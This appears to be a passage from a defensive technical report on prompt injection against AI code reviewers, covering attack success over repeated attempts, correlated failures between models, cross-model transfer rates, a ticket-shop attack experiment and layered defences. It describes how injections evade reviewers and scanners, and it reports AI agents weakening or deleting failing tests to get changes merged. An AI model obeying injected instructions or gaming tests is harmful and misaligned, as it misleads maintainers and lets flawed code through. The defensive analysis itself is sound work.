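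If every attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent injection attempt has a 2% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Even at 0.2%, the single-attempt rate for Opus 5, the probability reaches 86% after 1,000 attempts. A model could fail at most about once in 19,500 attempts to keep that probability below 5% over 1,000 attempts.

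The attempts are independent only if the result of one gives no information about the next. Opus 4.5's results on the benchmark of very strong attacks show how inaccurate the formula can be.

| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

One likely reason is that some tasks are harder to attack than others. Suppose that each attack attempt succeeds 4% of the time on half of a model's tasks and never on the other half. The average rate is 2%, but the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds on a randomly chosen task is only about 44%, compared with 64% if every task had the 2% rate. More attempts could never raise that 44% above 50%. Repeating the same text may also add little if the model nearly always ignores it.

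The formula can also understate the danger, because an attacker who improves the text after each failure has a better chance on later attempts. In the competition, attacks on several models began to succeed more often after 4,000 to 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues think this may be because participants found effective strategies and then reused them.

If thousands of projects use the same model and similar instructions, an injection that works on one may work on many others. An average attack success rate of 1% could then come from a few attacks that succeed on almost every project, while most fail on all of them.

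A project can reduce the number of attempts by limiting how often an outsider can trigger a review. However, an attacker can often test an injected instruction on the same commercial model elsewhere and submit only a version that works, so the project would see one attempt even if the attacker had made hundreds.

The formula also shows that a model with a perfect score may still be vulnerable. A model that fails 6.7% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing all 43 attacks in a replay like Nakibly and Babo's. A model that fails 2.3% of the time would have the same chance of passing all 129 browser scenarios. Both calculations assume that the tests are independent and resemble later attacks, but a determined attacker will look for texts that don't resemble the tests.

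### Whether a model could prevent injection

The weakness may be inherent. Language models are useful because they can follow instructions in ordinary language, and whether an instruction is legitimate depends on the context. Bazinska and colleagues therefore describe these vulnerabilities as "insecure features rather than bugs to be patched". The proof by Pant and colleagues supports this view where its assumptions hold. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

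Dziemian and colleagues also point to attacks that work across many models, which suggest a weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. But those models have similar designs and training, so the finding doesn't rule out that a different kind of model could resist such attacks.

Designs such as ASIDE try to separate instructions from data inside the model. ASIDE offers no guarantee, but a future design might provably ensure that the code under review can affect the model's answer but not which question it answers. A reviewer built on such a design would always ignore an order in the code to approve `find_account`. To resist false comments, it would also have to check every relevant claim correctly, which is much the same problem as reviewing the code without mistakes.

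Claims that a product already prevents injection often refer to controls outside the model. PYMNTS, for example, says Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control to "deterministically prevent" indirect injection. FIDES does this by blocking forbidden tool calls, which does not protect the model's own judgement.

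## What several layers of defence achieve together

No model resists every injection, and software outside the model can't tell a correct verdict from a false one. Projects therefore combine several controls so that one can still work when another fails, an approach called defence in depth. How much this helps depends largely on whether a single attack can defeat several controls at once.

### Controls that always hold and controls that usually do

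A deterministic control, such as a read-only token, holds for everything its policy covers. Prompt rules, detectors, a model's own resistance and a person's attention are probabilistic controls, which fail at some rate. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends deterministic controls wherever software outside the model can express the security property, and probabilistic ones to reduce the remaining risk.

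Human approval is only partly deterministic, although the survey lists it as deterministic. Software can guarantee that nothing merges before a maintainer approves it, but the maintainer may approve a change without noticing the flaw.

Adding another deterministic control helps if it covers something the existing ones don't. For example, a project that already uses a read-only token can also block network access. Two controls over the same action also help, in case one is faulty. However, adding more of these controls does not prevent a false approval.

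### Two reviewers reading the same injection

Suppose the project in the running example adds a second AI reviewer and requires both to approve each change. An injection misleads each reviewer in 2% of attempts. If p is that rate and ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' failures, the probability that both fail is

P = p² + ρp(1 − p)

| Correlation | Both reviewers fail | Second fails when the first has failed |
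|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.04% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 1.02% | 51% |
| 1 (always together) | 2% | 100% |

A second reviewer whose errors were independent of the first's would make a false approval 50 times less likely, but if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reviewer would only cut the rate by about half.

Two reviewers' failures can be correlated even if the reviewers never communicate, because some injections are more effective than others. Suppose that 4% of injections mislead each reviewer half the time, and the rest never work. Each reviewer then fails in 2% of attempts. Even if the reviewers respond independently to any given injection, both fail in 1% of attempts (4% × ½ × ½), which is a correlation of about 0.49.

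The same reasoning applies to any set of layers that an attack has to get past. Together they fail no more often than the best layer alone, as long as adding a layer doesn't weaken another. They do much better than the best layer only if they fail on different inputs.

The failure rate also depends on the project's merge rule. If one approval from either reviewer is enough, an attacker needs to mislead only one of them. The failure rate then rises from 2% to 3.96% if the reviewers are independent, and to 2.98% at a correlation of 0.5. Requiring both approvals avoids this increase but delays more honest work. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of sound changes, the two together could reject almost 10%.

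### How often different models fail together

There seems to be no published correlation coefficient for models reading the same injection. The closest evidence is transfer rates, which measure how often an attack that worked on one model also works on another. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, these rates were 44% to 81% for attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. If models reviewing code behaved the same way, a second model would stop between 19% and 56% of the attacks that mislead Opus 4.5.

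Even that may overstate the value of using a different model. When the researchers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. Some of the others presumably failed by chance, so a second run of the same model might also stop a fair share of attacks. On the other hand, participants could adapt a successful text for other models, which may have inflated the transfer rates. The competition measured harmful actions across many kinds of task, so the rates for code review verdicts could differ.

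Transfer is much weaker in the other direction. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 worked on Opus only 1% to 5% of the time. Adding Opus to one of these models would therefore help a great deal, but mainly because Opus is more resistant. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Injections that hijacked GPT-5 also hijacked other models in 82.5% of cases on average, and the injections that beat the strongest model were roughly a subset of those that beat weaker ones. If two reviewers fit this pattern exactly, the weaker one would add no protection, because it would fail whenever the stronger one did.

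Using reviewers from different model families gives more protection against automatically optimised injections than using reviewers from one family. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) found that these injections transfer between models in the same family but largely fail on models from other families.

Different models also make similar mistakes when nobody is attacking them. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority's answer. When Knight and Leveson tested this in a classic experiment, programs written by separate human teams often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to twelve language models, using 224 problems and five programming languages.

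Programs written by the models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Taking a majority vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. That figure fell below 30% when one model wrote all the programs. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the style of prompt. If the same holds for code review, using two models will help much more than giving one model two different prompts.

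*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) reports more encouraging results for AI judges, which are models that grade other models' answers. Injection attacks succeeded up to 73.8% of the time against the small model Gemma-3-4B, and a majority vote among seven different models reduced this to 19.3%. Gemma was the most vulnerable of the open-weight models, so some of the improvement may have come from adding stronger judges.

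Majority voting by itself can even make an attack more likely to succeed. If attacks misled each of three judges 73.8% of the time, independently, they would mislead a majority 83% of the time. A project can avoid this by requiring every reviewer to approve, since adding a required approval can't make a false merge more likely.

Layers around a single model can also overlap. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, protective instructions cut the attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while a separate classifier, Llama Guard, cut it only to 44.0%. Using both would cut the rate to about 10.8% if they worked independently, but would leave it at 14.3% if the classifier caught only attacks that the instructions had already stopped. An extra layer can also do harm, since paraphrasing raised the success rate for two of the five models.

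### Checking a verdict without trusting it

Tests, static analysis, a second model and a human reviewer can each contradict the AI reviewer's verdict. They are most useful when the text that misled the AI reviewer can't influence them.

#### Tests

A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one, so a reassuring comment in the code has no effect on the outcome. For `find_account`, a test could look up a customer called O'Brien. The apostrophe would break the database command that the function builds, and the test would fail. A test that looked up only "Smith" would pass and miss the flaw.

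The author of a pull request can often change the tests as well as the code. OWASP warns that AI agents sometimes get a change through by deleting or weakening failing tests, or by writing tests that expect the faulty behaviour. A contributor could do the same on purpose. OWASP recommends automatic checks that flag deleted or weakened tests, and that people write the tests for security-critical functions by hand. A project can also run its own copy of the tests, which the pull request can't alter. Since testing runs a stranger's code, it should happen in an isolated job without secrets.

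Tests written by a model may miss the same errors that the model misses. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which such tests focused on errors typical of models and neglected the wider variety of human mistakes. It also concludes that AI review is unreliable without a deterministic standard of correctness. Tests based on a written specification can provide one, but only for behaviour that someone thought to specify.

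#### Static analysis

Prompt injection doesn't work on a static analyser that follows fixed rules, as long as the project disables comments that tell the analyser to skip a line. Cross-checking with static analysis worked best in Thornton's experiments, but static analysers still miss many flaws.

Published detection rates can also overstate how well a scanner works against a deliberate attack. Suppose a scanner misses 20% of flaws and an injection misleads the reviewer 2% of the time. If the failures were independent, only 0.4% of attacks would get past both. But an attacker can run a public scanner in advance and submit only a flaw that it misses. The scanner then stops none of that attacker's submissions, and 2% get past both. The scanner still forces the attacker to find a flaw it doesn't recognise.

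#### A second model with different input

A second model is more likely to fail on different injections from the first if it reads different text. For example, one reviewer could read the whole pull request while another reads the code without the description, commit messages or comments. An injection in the description then can't influence the second reviewer, provided that reviewer never sees the first one's comment, which might repeat the injection's false claim in new words.

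Both reviewers still need to read the executable code, so an attacker can put instructions aimed at both in its names and strings. The second reviewer does not see the contributor's explanation, so it may also object to sound changes that the first one understands.

#### Human review

An instruction addressed to an AI model is unlikely to work on a person, so human reviewers and the model will probably fail on different injections. But a false claim about the code may deceive both, and people have limited time and attention.

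Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that human review of code written by AI agents turns into rubber-stamping because the code looks right, the tests pass and careful reading takes too much effort. He adds that reviewers come under more pressure as agents write more code and the queue grows. He also cites a 2015 study of Microsoft in which the researchers concluded that code reviews rarely catch deep errors in logic. That study predates AI coding agents, and Monperrus presents no new measurements of approval fatigue.

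OWASP describes a related problem called anchoring, in which reviewers concentrate on the requested change and overlook the agent's edits to unrelated files. Agents often make such edits, and OWASP calls anchoring the most common failure in reviewing their work. It advises reviewers to look at every changed file individually and projects to require particular reviewers for sensitive files. Detailed records of an agent's actions may not help much, since Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complex for people to inspect effectively in practice. These are all expert judgements, without figures for how often people miss flaws.

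People and agents may also see different text. Besides hidden comments and invisible characters, OWASP warns about bidirectional control characters, which can make text appear in a different order from the one a program reads. It recommends automatic checks for such characters.

This difference helps in one way, because a hidden instruction can't persuade a person who doesn't see it. But it also hides the evidence that someone tried to mislead the AI reviewer. The human reviewer may then read a confident AI comment without knowing where its reasoning came from, so the injection can still influence the human's decision. Maintainers can reduce this risk by examining the code before they read the AI reviewer's comment and by using software that warns them about hidden text.

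### The ticket shop experiment

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, propose defences at the prompt, model, application and network levels. They tested an invented concert and ticket website rather than a code reviewer. An AI assistant on the site answers questions by fetching web addresses from the site's own server. The attacks tried to make the assistant fetch administrative pages on that server that outsiders can't reach.

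In four direct attacks, the attacker typed into the chat. In an indirect attack, the attacker left text in a concert review, which the assistant read when an ordinary visitor asked about the concert. The researchers ran each attack ten times on seven models, first without protective rules in the prompt, then with a list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others.

| Model | Direct attacks that worked, no rules (of 40) | Indirect attacks, no rules (of 10) | Indirect attacks, with rules (of 10) |
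|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40 | 6 | 10 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 13 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The rules stopped every direct attack on all seven models. Their effect on the indirect attack varied, with GPT-oss going from five failures to none and Llama from six to ten. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian conclude that the rules made Llama more vulnerable, but they had also changed the injected text to claim that the list of permitted addresses had been extended, which may have caused the increase. The ten trials also took place in one conversation, so each could influence the next.

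The list of permitted addresses was only text in the prompt, not a deterministic control, so the model that read the injection also had to apply the list. Two of the models resisted every attack even without the rules, so the choice of model made at least as much difference as the prompt did.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recommend the application and network controls but did not test them. The application would build each address itself from a known concert number, so the model could no longer choose where to send a request. The network would block the assistant from reaching internal pages. If both controls worked correctly, they would stop these attacks even on Llama.

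Similar controls could restrict an AI code reviewer to a list of allowed addresses, but software can't keep a comparable list of pull requests that deserve approval.

### Where to invest

Some specialists would design every system as if the attacker already controlled the model. A project can't retrain a commercial model, but it can limit the model's permissions, and those limits stay the same when someone invents a new attack or the provider replaces the model. Developers can also inspect and test the limits like other software. Dongol's fence theorem proves that one such limit prevents leaks under its stated conditions. Dziemian and colleagues call for defences of this kind because some attacks worked across many models and scenarios. The lifecycle survey suggests that untrusted language should never directly authorise an external action.

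Layered defences work better against stolen secrets and unwanted changes than against false verdicts. A sandbox can block actions an agent doesn't need, but if a reviewer's approval counts, the sandbox has to let it approve changes.

This difficulty is a reason to improve the models themselves. A project can treat the AI reviewer's verdict as advice and have a person decide, but that person then has to examine the code almost as carefully as before. The AI reviewer saves work only to the extent that people rely on it, and its resistance to injection matters more as they do. The outside checks also have gaps, because scanners recognise only certain flaws, other models share some of the same weaknesses, and people get tired. If the possible damage stays the same, a model that fails a tenth as often cuts the expected loss from each attempt by 90%. Differences of this size already exist between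 models. In the public competition, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded about one-seventeenth as often as attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even if a model rarely fails, repeated attempts may still succeed, and a model that resists injected instructions may still accept false claims. But for a project that counts AI approvals, little except human work can replace progress on both problems.

Monperrus draws a more radical conclusion from the limits of human review. He argues that agents can find defects, enforce style and explain changes more cheaply than people, and that having agents write code for people to review only creates a bottleneck. For most changes he would replace the human reviewer with several independent agents, possibly based on different models, which would all have to agree. People would still handle high-risk changes, major design decisions, regulated code where a named person is legally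 responsible, and any change the agents were uncertain about.

His strongest point is that requiring human approval may provide little assurance if nobody has time to read the code. A project could make better use of people by having them study a few dangerous changes closely instead of skimming hundreds. But his evidence that agents are capable comes mainly from ordinary programming tasks and reviews in which no attacker was trying to mislead them.

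Monperrus accepts that prompt injection has no complete solution and says organisations must treat it as a "first-class threat model". He also acknowledges that a model may overlook its own typical mistakes when it reviews code it wrote. His proposal therefore depends on the agents failing on different inputs, but the transfer rates give reason to doubt that they would. Agreement among several agents could even make people more confident in a false verdict.

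Relying on agents to involve a person when they are uncertain is another weak point, because an agent misled by an injection may report no uncertainty. The proposal would be safer if ordinary software sent changes to a person based on which files they affect, regardless of what the agents concluded.

### The layers in the running example

The table applies these controls to the public project from the running example, including some that the project could add. It assumes that the software works correctly and that a change must pass every check before merging.

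| Layer | What it guarantees | What it makes less likely | What it leaves untouched | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing HTML comments from descriptions | Text in those comments never reaches the reviewer | Attacks hidden from human readers | Visible text, code and names | Loss of some legitimate notes |
| Detector for injected text | Nothing above the chosen score gets through | Familiar kinds of injection | New wording and many false claims | False alarms, especially in security projects |
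| Model with higher resistance | Nothing | Obedience to injected orders | New attacks and ordinary review mistakes | Possibly a higher price or more unanswered requests |
| Output-shape check | Only permitted verdicts and severities, and a comment of at most 500 characters | Software misreading an answer | A false "approve" | Less room for explanation |
| Read-only copy and no secrets | The reviewer can't change the repository or reveal secrets | Serious damage after a successful injection | A false "approve" | Some tests have to run elsewhere |
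| The project's own tests | The code passed those tests | Faults in behaviour that the tests cover | Flaws that no test covers | Writing tests and running them in isolation |
| Static analysis | No merge while the scanner reports a blocking fault | Known types of flaw | Flaws the scanner misses, which an attacker can look for in advance | False alarms and maintenance |
| Second model that reads only code | The description and comments can't influence it | False approval by both models | Misleading names and strings, and shared weaknesses | Another review fee and more honest changes held up |
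| Human approval | No merge without a maintainer's approval | Merging a flaw that a careful reader would notice | Flaws that are hard to spot, and careless approval | Maintainers' time and slower merges |
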